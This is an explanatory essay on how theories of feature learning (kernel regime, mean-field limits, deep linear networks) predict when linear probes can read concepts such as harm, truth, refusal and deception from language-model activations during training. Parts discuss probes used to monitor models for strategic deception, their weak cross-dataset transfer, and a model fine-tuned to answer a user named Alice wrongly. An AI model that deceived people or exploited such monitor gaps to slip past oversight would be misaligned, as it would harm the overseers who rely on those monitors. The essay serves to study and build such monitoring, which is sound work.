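# What theories of feature learning predict about when safety-relevant concepts become linearly readable

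## What does it mean for a concept to be linearly readable?

A concept such as harm or truth is linearly readable in a neural network when a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers is enough to detect it. Much safety work on language models relies on this property. Several mathematical theories of feature learning describe how training changes those internal numbers, so they might help predict when in training a given concept becomes readable. Few of the theorists had safety in mind, so most of what their results imply about harm or deception is inference that goes beyond what they proved.

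Developers monitor language models with probes, small detectors that run on a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool that developers must retrain for every new model. A linear probe detects a concept little better than chance until the concept becomes linearly readable, so anyone who wants to monitor a model during training needs to know when that happens.

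### Layers, training and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A stack of layers computes these probabilities. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, combines these numbers using adjustable weights, and passes on a new list for each token. The list a layer computes for one token is called an activation, a vector usually written h. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, h has 3,584 entries.

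The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that really came next. It then computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew, and moves every weight a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

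This procedure is called gradient descent, and each round of it is a training step. The models in Pythia, an open family often used to study training, were each trained for 143,000 steps. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, that researchers can examine later. Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining. Post-training then uses instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others.

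### The probe and its score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed to leave the network alone and fit a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to a single score, wᵀh + b. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds the results and b, and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a cut-off. The vector w is a direction in activation space. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because taking a reading does not change the network.

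Probes use a *linear* classifier to measure how easily information can be read from a layer. No layer can add information about the input that the layer below lacked, so if a photograph shows a lion, the raw pixels already determine that. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it with a picture of a lion beside a hex dump of a file. The dump holds more information, but a person couldn't read it quickly enough to act on it. Training can make information easier to read even when it was present from the start.

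The usual measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the probe gives the positive one the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off and does not depend on how common the positives are.

Now suppose that the scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two averages lie s apart. Draw one score from each class and subtract. The difference has average s and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the chance that it is above zero is

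AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive this formula and check it by simulation. It held up well for AUROCs below 0.8 to 0.9 and less well when the data were strongly skewed.

| Gap s | AUROC | Positives caught if 1% of negatives raise an alarm |
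|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

The last column is Φ(s − 2.33), calculated from the same bell curves. Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a monitor would miss nearly two thirds of the cases at a tolerable false alarm rate of 1%. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) report probes with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 that catch 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate on unrelated chats. They still judge this insufficient as a robust defence.

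In thousands of dimensions, the gap between the classes depends on the direction along which it is measured. Let Δμ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how examples spread within a class. If both classes are Gaussian with the same Σ, the best possible probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, a known result that Sadeghi and Becker (2026) restate in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The gap along this direction is s = √(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ). So training can make a concept more readable by moving the class averages apart or by reducing unrelated variation within each class.

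### Four ways to date a concept

Suppose a concept's gap s is zero until step 100 and then grows steadily by 1 with every tenfold increase in training steps. The concept becomes readable at about step 550 if the threshold is an AUROC of 0.70, step 6,500 if it is 0.90, and step 21,000 if it is 0.95. The choice of metric can also mislead. AUROC rises by 0.16 as s goes from 1 to 2 but by only 0.06 as s goes from 2 to 3, so progress appears to slow. Over the same two intervals, the error (1 − AUROC) falls by a factor of three and then by a factor of nearly five. Wu and Wei plot the error on a logarithmic scale for this reason.

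The most common way to date when a concept becomes linearly readable is to find the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy reaches a threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied this rule to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model, with a threshold of 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all 16 layers. One of the test sets consists of sentence pairs in which a mild word changes the moral sense of an action, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him. Accuracy on this set reached 0.70 at step 5,000 on average, but the step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the examples were split between training and testing.

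Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, avoid the threshold by looking for the steepest rise. For a score M measured at checkpoints t₁, t₂ and so on, they find the interval with the largest value of

(M(tᵢ₊₁) − M(tᵢ)) / (log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ)

and date the concept to the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(tᵢ·tᵢ₊₁). This has its own oddity. On the imaginary curve above, the AUROC climbs fastest right after step 100, when the probe hardly beats guessing. Averaging over layers can also produce a date that describes almost none of them. When Wang and colleagues probed Pythia-1B for how common a token is, the score rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five layers and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight others, and the combined date fell in between.

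Another approach measures how many labelled examples the probe needs. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) judges a representation by the curve of probe loss against the amount of labelled data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses coding theory instead, and counts the bits that someone who knows the labels must send so that someone who sees only the activations can recover them. A shorter message means that the labels are easier to extract, and its length reflects both the probe's final quality and the effort needed to reach it. To date when a concept becomes readable, one fixes a budget, say 500 labels, and takes the first checkpoint at which a probe trained on that budget is good enough. The budget matters a good deal, and a researcher with a million labels will usually date a concept earlier than one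 with 500. Even among finished models, Wu and Wei found that covering half the distance from chance to the best reachable error took 8,200 labels for a small model and 240 for a large one.

The most demanding rule is transfer, which counts a concept as readable only once a probe works on kinds of example absent from its training data. Reblitz-Richardson's moral pairs come in four constructions, which turn on the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved. A probe trained on three of them and tested on the fourth beat a word-counting classifier by step 2,000, passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off around 0.82 near step 9,000. Add the ordinary threshold date of 5,000, and one concept in one model has four dates. (The harder test gives an earlier crossing of 0.70, perhaps because the ordinary rule averages in the weak layers.)

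A probe that works on one dataset can fail on others. In the LessWrong post *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, probes scored a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own dataset but 0.468 on other deception datasets. A monitor will be used on text that nobody collected in advance, so its owner should care about when in training a probe starts to transfer across datasets. For testing a theory, the full curve of probe performance over training is better than any single date, because a theory predicts how a signal grows and any date depends on a threshold the experimenter chose.

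### What a probe score has to beat

A flexible enough probe can score well by memorising. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired a real task, tagging each word with its part of speech, with a control task. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

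On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but memorised much more, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

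High selectivity does not seem to be enough to show that a representation encodes a safety concept, although a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the property being probed. If the harmful examples in a dataset mention weapons and the harmless ones mention cakes, a probe that detects only vocabulary will do well on new examples from the same source and fail on random labels, so its selectivity will be high. To check for this, the probe can be compared with a word-only baseline, a classifier that receives the words of the text but no activations.

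Such baselines can be strong. In Reblitz-Richardson's four datasets, word counts alone reached accuracies of 0.86, 0.80, 0.63 and 0.59, and the probes crossed the threshold in the same order, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 6,000. Reblitz-Richardson concedes that these steps may reflect how easy each dataset is as much as what the model had learned by then. Similarly, Wang and colleagues used a probe that predicts whether the coming verb is singular or plural. The last word before the verb was enough for 84.7% accuracy, so only the rise from there to 93%, after roughly 1,000 steps, is evidence about the network.

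Wu and Wei found that the label can be predicted from words alone in many publicly available safety datasets, and built their own dataset from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the few words that determine the label. The baselines should also include an untrained network, because some probes work even on layers with random weights.

### Readable and used are different things

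A probe can detect a concept that has no effect on the model's output. Alain and Bengio noted that the training loss pushes only the final layer to make classes linearly separable; separability in earlier layers is a by-product. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs, then measure how its answers change.

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. Suppose, for example, that h has two entries, where the first is the concept plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first and recovers the concept exactly. But the classes differ only in the first entry. Pushing h along the probe's direction also changes the second entry, which is unrelated to the concept and may be used by later layers for something else.

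Sadeghi and Becker looked for this effect in three language models. They built a range of directions from a noise-correcting probe to the plain difference between class averages, and compared how strongly each one steered the model at a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed their directions by formula, so the result may not hold for every trained probe.

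In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) used trained probes on 50 concepts and four model families. In a given context, the output was sensitive to only about 1% of the dimensions in the activation, and many probe directions had little effect on it. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to the influential part of the activation, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while detection fell by 3%. Many directions appear to detect a concept about equally well, and ordinary probe training does not favor the one the model uses.

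Failed steering results need careful interpretation. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear map recovered whether an answer was true with a perfect score, but small pushes along the same direction did not systematically increase the rate of truthful answers. That rate was already zero before steering, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

Whether the model needs a feature that can be read from it may matter less for monitoring than it seems, since a monitor only has to flag the right cases. It matters more for theory, because gradient descent responds to whatever affects the loss. An argument that training must build a feature the model needs does not automatically apply to one that is merely readable.

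### What the labels refer to

Truth is a label on a statement. In one of Wu and Wei's pairs, the first statement says that a man named Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is true, and the second replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. A labeller needs a reference work to tell which is right, but does not need to know anything about the model. In their sycophancy dataset, a user makes the same claims and the assistant agrees every time, so the label also depends only on whether the claim is false.

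Harm is a label on a request, and once someone has fixed a definition, the text of the request is enough to decide the label. In one pair of requests, the harmful one asks which printer makes twenty-pound notes that could pass as real, and the harmless one asks about stage money.

Refusal is a property of the model's response. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated it from harm by collecting harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Models also decline requests that are beyond their abilities or too vague, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026)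 finds distinct directions for these kinds of refusal. Anyone can label a refusal by reading the response, but each checkpoint writes its own responses, so the labels change along with the model. This makes it harder to date when refusal becomes linearly readable than to do the same for falsehood, because a false statement stays false at every checkpoint.

Deception is the hardest of the four to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and statements that a model "knows" to be false but makes without intent to deceive. The paper discusses a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. A trained reflex would explain those answers as well as a plan to mislead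 her. A model told to play a liar raises the same doubt. The transcript can be identical whether or not the model intends to deceive, so the label depends on claims about the model's beliefs and goals. Researchers can only test those claims indirectly, by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. To determine when deception appears during training, they would have to repeat those tests at every checkpoint, including early ones where it is doubtful that the model has beliefs or goals of the required kind.

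## What can be read from a network whose features do not change?

The simplest case for a theory of feature learning is the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, in which a network learns no features. Its outputs change during training while its hidden activations stay almost fixed. Pretraining does not work this way; if it did, a probe would read a concept equally well from the first checkpoint and the last. But the regime helps explain why probes can score highly on networks with random weights.

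### A network that is linear in its weights

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the random starting weights. If training moves the weights only a little, a first-order expansion is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the network's output on x with respect to the weights, not the gradient of the loss. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can be a complicated function of x. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as features, and the random initial weights determine them. Training changes only how much each feature contributes to the output.

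Now take one training step on an example x′. Gradient descent moves the weights by −η·r·∇f(x′; θ₀), where η is the learning rate and r is the slope of the loss at the current output (for a squared loss, the prediction minus the target). Put this into the expansion, and the output on any other input x changes by

−η · r · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output at x. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved that in fully connected networks, K approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, and stays fixed throughout training. To see how quickly K settles as width increases, they trained networks to output the product of two inputs. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown in a network with 500 neurons per layer but had hardly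 changed in one with 10,000.

Even with a fixed kernel, the network's output fits some parts of the target before others. Under a squared loss, the error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), with a different rate λ for each. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest rates for a batch of handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the first component shrinks about 42 times faster than the second.

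Increasing width is only one way to put a network in this regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) traces the regime to the scale of the output. If you multiply a network's output by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output. The linear approximation holds over such a short distance. If the output starts at zero, then for any fixed training time, the gap between the network and its linear version shrinks in proportion to 1/α as α grows.

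### Why the activations barely move

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, work through the case of one hidden layer. Let the layer have m neurons, where neuron i computes hᵢ = φ(uᵢ·x) for some non-linear function φ, and let the output be

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢhᵢ

The factor 1/√m keeps the output at a moderate size when the weights are random. It also appears in the gradient for uᵢ, so a training step moves each activation by only about 1/√m. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, an activation of size 1 changes by about 0.01.

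The output changes much more because the small changes are coordinated. Each neuron's change is proportional to its own output weight vᵢ, so the products of the two all have the same sign. The output then adds up 10,000 contributions of about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 each, which makes a total of 1. (The output weights move as well, and this adds a change of similar size.)

### A flat curve for every concept

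Most probes have a penalty on the size of their weights. Split the probe's weight vector w into a combination of the training activations and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder affects no score on the training set and only adds to the penalty, so the best probe has none. Its score on a new input x is therefore

wᵀh(x) + b = Σ cⱼ h(xⱼ)·h(x) + b

where the xⱼ are the labelled examples. The coefficients cⱼ also depend only on the labels and on inner products between activations. Two networks with the same inner products will give the same probe scores, even if their individual activations differ.

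Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel regime, these inner products, divided by m, do not change during training in the limit of infinite width. They conclude that pretraining has no effect when the network's last layer is discarded and a new linear layer, such as a probe, is fitted to the frozen activations. The probe's AUROC for harm or truth would therefore be the same at every checkpoint, so it would pass any given threshold at step 0 or never. The theorem covers fully connected networks trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. Applying it to safety concepts is an inference, but a small one, since only the labels change. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and describes pretraining in this limit as "futile".

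Jacot and colleagues point out that the activations' collective variation remains significant even as each one moves less, so a probe could in principle pick it up. The network's output layer, which is a linear readout of the last hidden layer, does so. But its weight vector has a length of about 1, while a probe that uses differences already present in the random activations needs a length of only about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the penalty on squared length is about 10,000 times larger for the output layer's solution, which rules it out for any probe with a meaningful penalty.

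Dropping the penalty is not enough either when there are fewer labels than entries in the activation. Gradient descent started from zero then finds the shortest weight vector that fits, which again depends only on inner products. To avoid this dependence, a probe would need both a weak penalty and more labels than entries. Many real probes may meet both conditions, since an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has only 3,584 entries. A rising probe curve therefore does not quite prove that a network has left the kernel regime, at least when the concept is close to something the network learned to output.

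### XOR without any training

A network with fixed random features can make some concepts linearly readable that are not linearly readable from its input. Suppose that protecting a friend or exposing a criminal is right, while exposing a friend or protecting a criminal is wrong. Let x₁ be 1 for "protect" and −1 for "expose", and let x₂ be 1 for "friend" and −1 for "criminal". The action is wrong when x₁ and x₂ have different signs, a rule known as XOR (exclusive or).

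No linear probe on x₁ and x₂ can detect which actions are wrong. Without the constant b, the two wrong actions score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂), and the two right ones score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂). Whichever pair of scores is further from zero, the probe ranks two of the four wrong-right pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so the AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of weights.

Now send the two inputs through neurons with random weights a₁ and a₂ and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, each neuron computes, on these four inputs,

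½ [a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + max(|a₁|, |a₂|) ± min(|a₁|, |a₂|)·x₁x₂]

with a plus sign if a₁ and a₂ have the same sign. The last term contains x₁x₂, which is the XOR label up to its sign. A probe on several neurons can choose its weights so that the x₁ and x₂ terms cancel and the product remains. If the random weights come from a bell curve, three neurons are enough for a perfect score in 15 of 16 draws, and ten neurons fail about once in 260,000. The network itself needs no training.

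### What higher orders cost

XOR was easy because it had only two inputs. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies what a linear readout of random neurons can fit when there are d inputs. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, the readout fits only polynomials of degree up to ℓ, however many labels it has. With unlimited neurons, having between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) labels imposes the same limit. These results are for inputs on a sphere. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) also covers inputs of ±1 and shows that the smaller of the number of neurons and the number of labels determines what the readout can learn.

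XOR generalises to k inputs as their parity, the product x₁x₂…xₖ, which has degree k. Reading it from random features takes roughly d^k neurons and d^k labels, where d is the total number of inputs. With d = 100 and ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 of each for the parity of two inputs, a million for three and 100 million for four. A layer of 3,584 random neurons would be too narrow even for two. No number of ReLU neurons without bias terms can read the parity of three inputs because, as Ghorbani and colleagues note, each such neuron is a linear function plus an even one.

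In the kernel regime, the network's output can do better than a probe on its hidden layer. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a linearised network that trains its first layer can fit polynomials one degree higher than a probe on the untrained layer can at the same width. With between d and d² neurons, the network can output a product of two inputs that the probe cannot read. The extra degree comes from the small coordinated changes described above.

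Networks that change their features can need much less width. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied labels that depend on how many of k relevant patterns an input contains, with parity as a special case. They proved that a linear model on N features chosen before seeing the data, with weights of length B, cannot bring the loss much below a fixed level unless √N·B grows like 2^k. A trained two-layer network reaches a small error with a width that grows only polynomially. A small set of features would be enough for any one version of the task, but there are exponentially many versions, and features fixed in advance must work for all of them.

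The saving from training depends on the data. Shi and colleagues needed inputs whose structure contains information about the relevant patterns. For parities on uniformly random inputs, *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) shows that training reduces the number of neurons needed to one that does not grow with d, but it still requires on the order of d^k examples.

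These theorems do not give the order of harm or truth as functions of text. Where single words are enough to predict the label, the order is one, and an untrained network should do well. Truth is different because nothing in the sentence reveals whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army or the Marine Corps, and random features encode no facts. A probe on random features could memorise its training statements but should be at chance on new facts, and in the kernel regime it would stay at chance throughout pretraining.

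### Probes on untrained networks

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) tested how much a probe can read from an untrained transformer. The task was one step of the Collatz map, which turns an even number n into n/2 and an odd one into 3n + 1. The network took the base-8 digits of n as input and output the digits of the result. The paper used linear probes to predict four properties from the activations of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the input. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new numbers.

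| What the probe reads | n mod 16 | Carry into digit 1 | Leading digit of the result | Total carry depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits, no network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Untrained encoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.904 |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.992 |

The remainder of n after division by 16 depends only on the last two digits, and a probe reads it perfectly without any network. Someone who probed only the trained encoder might have concluded that it had learned modular arithmetic. A control task would not have exposed the mistake, because probes trained on random labels scored at chance on every row.

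The leading digit of the result depends on several input digits, and the untrained encoder raises accuracy on it from 0.607 to 0.852. This is probably the same effect as in the XOR example, with random non-linear features providing combinations of digits that the raw input lacks. Training adds another 0.14, most of it by step 2,000, although the network did not solve the task on new numbers until about step 44,000.

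The theory also predicts that fixed random features need many labels, and Gomezjurado Gonzalez's results are consistent with this. A few hundred labelled numbers were enough to make the leading digit readable on the trained encoder, while the untrained one did worse at every number of labels tried. In another test, a new decoder (the half that writes the answer) learned from a frozen encoder. With 1,000 training numbers, it reached 96% accuracy on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With 50,000, the random encoder did at least as well as the trained one. All these runs used a single learning rate, so a better-tuned decoder might reach higher accuracy with the random encoder.

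Gomezjurado Gonzalez repeated the probing on Pythia-160M. When the model's weights were random, probes recovered n mod 2, 4 and 8 with an accuracy of 1.00, and recovered two properties that depend on the last two digits with accuracies between 0.73 and 0.94. By step 1,000 of pretraining, accuracy on those two properties had also reached 1.00. Someone who probed only the trained checkpoints would attribute all of this accuracy to pretraining, although most of it was present at step 0.

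### Where the regime fails

The rise in Pythia and the probe curves for moral content in OLMo-2 1B, which climbed over thousands of steps, are evidence against the kernel regime as an account of pretraining. Neither is conclusive, because the probes may have been flexible enough to fall under the exception above. Performance is a clearer test. Chizat and colleagues forced two image classifiers into the kernel regime by multiplying their outputs by ten million, then trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A wide ResNet reached 56.7% accuracy on new images and a wide VGG-11 reached 61.7%, compared with 91.0% and 89.7% with ordinary training. Some of the gap comes from slow optimisation, since the linearised networks also fitted their training images poorly. But in other work, a linearised network designed to avoid this problem still reached only 77.4%.

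Yang and Hu's language example used Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but they separated into two groups in an infinitely wide network that does learn features. Yang and Hu call the absence of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practice. The theory remains useful because it can be solved, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still includes kernel regression and the lazy limit among the field's working tools.

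Very wide networks can still learn features, depending on how their starting weights and learning rates scale with width. Yang and Hu considered all the ways to scale these in a fully connected network. They proved that if training is stable and changes the output at all, the infinitely wide network either follows a fixed kernel or learns features, but not both. PyTorch's default scaling leads to a fixed kernel in the infinite-width limit, although networks of ordinary width still learn features under it. Other scalings, including the mean-field limit for one hidden layer, let the activations change substantially at any width.

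## In what order does a feature-learning network acquire features?

Feature-learning networks acquire some features long before others. Theorists have worked out the order for a few simple networks. These networks first learn features that are common and strongly tied to the output, and they usually take longer to learn features that depend on a combination of inputs. This suggests that harm should become linearly readable early in training and deception late, although no theorem covers language models.

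### Letting the neurons move

A large output multiplier puts a network in the kernel regime, whereas a small one leads it to learn features, because the weights have to move a long way to change the output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With a multiplier of 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved, but with a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

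For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, feature learning at any width requires dividing the output by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢ·x)

With 10,000 neurons, each one now contributes only a ten-thousandth of its value. Even if all their changes point the same way, the output can change by 1 only if a typical activation changes by about 1. Under the kernel scaling, a change of 0.01 was enough. (The learning rate has to grow with m to make up for the smaller gradients.)

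The output is now an average over neurons. Picture each neuron as a point with coordinates u and v, so that the network is a cloud of points. As m grows, only the density ρ of the cloud matters. With a squared loss, gradient descent moves every point downhill on the surface

Ψ(u, v) = E[(f(x) − y) · v φ(u·x)]

which is the average product of the network's error and that neuron's contribution. The other neurons affect this surface only through f(x), so one equation for the density replaces the separate equations for all the weights:

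∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

This is the mean-field limit. It allows groups of neurons to drift towards directions that reduce the error, which the kernel limit rules out.

In a deep network, a scaling that suits one layer can prevent another from learning or make its activations diverge. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation avoids this by setting the initial weight size and learning rate separately for each layer. Training then changes every layer's activations as much as possible without making them diverge as the width increases. For the output layer, this means initial weights of about 1/width instead of 1/√width.

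Under these scalings, the inner products between activations change during training, so the proof that probe curves stay flat does not apply, and a probe's AUROC can rise. But the density equation rarely has a closed-form solution, so we usually can't use it directly to determine which concept's AUROC rises first. Theorists turned to linear networks to answer that question.

### A network that learns one association at a time

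Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input x by two weight matrices to give the output W₂W₁x. Such a network can learn only linear relations, but its training is non-linear because the two matrices multiply each other.

The training data enter through the matrix E[yxᵀ], which records how strongly each input goes with each output on average. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output and has a strength s. (From here on, s is the strength of a mode and not the gap between two classes of probe scores.)

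Now assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that the initial weights are small, and that each mode starts with its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then do not interact. For a single mode, let p be the weight into the hidden layer and q the weight out of it. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. Write a = pq for the strength the network has learned so far. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

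τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The growth of a is proportional to a itself. It is slow while a is tiny, fastest when a reaches s/2, and stops at s, so the learning curve has the shape of an S. Solving the equation for the time at which a mode that starts at a₀ reaches half its final strength gives

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

The table shows this calculation for a₀ = 0.001 and compares the result with that for a network that has only one weight matrix and starts from zero.

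| Strength s | Half-learning time, two matrices | Half-learning time, one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5τ | 0.7τ |
| 0.1 | 23τ | 0.7τ |
| 0.01 | 110τ | 0.7τ |

With one weight matrix, the strength of each mode grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where s is its final strength and τ is the same for every mode, so all modes are half learned at the same time. Modes are learned in order only because the network multiplies the weights of two layers.

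It also explains why learning looks like a series of steps. A mode takes about 2.2τ/s to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength, however small its starting value, but the wait before the climb gets longer as a₀ shrinks. With a₀ = 0.000001, the strongest mode in the table would reach the halfway point at 6.9τ instead of 3.5τ but would climb just as fast. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the limit of very small initial weights, in which the network's output between steps is the best approximation that the modes learned so far allow. During these periods, the weights sit near a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but can still fall in some direction.

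A network can learn modes in steps and still have a smooth loss curve. If thousands of modes have closely spaced strengths, their steps overlap, so the total loss falls steadily even though each mode follows its own S-curve.

A probe reads the hidden layer, where the activation along a mode has size √a. If the layer also contains unrelated variation of a fixed size, the gap between the two classes grows in proportion to √a, and the AUROC rises with it. Without such variation or a penalty on the probe's weights, a probe could read the mode from its tiny initial value at step 0. The square root reaches half its final size when a is s/4, so the probe should respond slightly before the output does.

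### What makes an association strong

Suppose an input is switched on in a fraction f of the training examples, and that it shifts the output by an amount g whenever it is on. If only one such input is on at a time and each affects different outputs, the strength of its mode is

s = f·g

Frequency and predictive value therefore have an equal effect on how fast a mode grows. The derivation above assumed that all inputs have the same variance, but inputs of different frequencies have different variances. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that in this case the variance changes the level at which a mode settles but not how fast it grows. Here the mode settles at g. With g = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, an input that is on in a tenth of the examples is half learned after 35τ, and one that is on in a thousandth is half learned after 3,450τ.

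The shift g is larger when a concept affects many outputs at once. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained linear networks to predict the properties of items, such as whether a canary can fly. They considered a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f properties, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f properties in total, and defined its coherence as

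C = SNR · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio comparing how often the shared properties occur inside and outside the category. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties exceeds this threshold (C = 1.26), but one of 30 items sharing 30 properties does not (C = 0.71). The same reasoning suggests that a language model would learn a concept sooner if the concept changes the odds of many following words rather than a few.

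When the items form a family tree, the broad distinctions have the largest strengths, so the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. After the network has learned what animals have in common but before it can tell birds from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, and later it falls. Similarly, if a language model separates true from false statements before it separates lies from honest mistakes, an early "deception" probe may detect falsehood and flag honest mistakes as well as lies. I infer this point about probes from the linear theory, and I know of no proof of it for language models.

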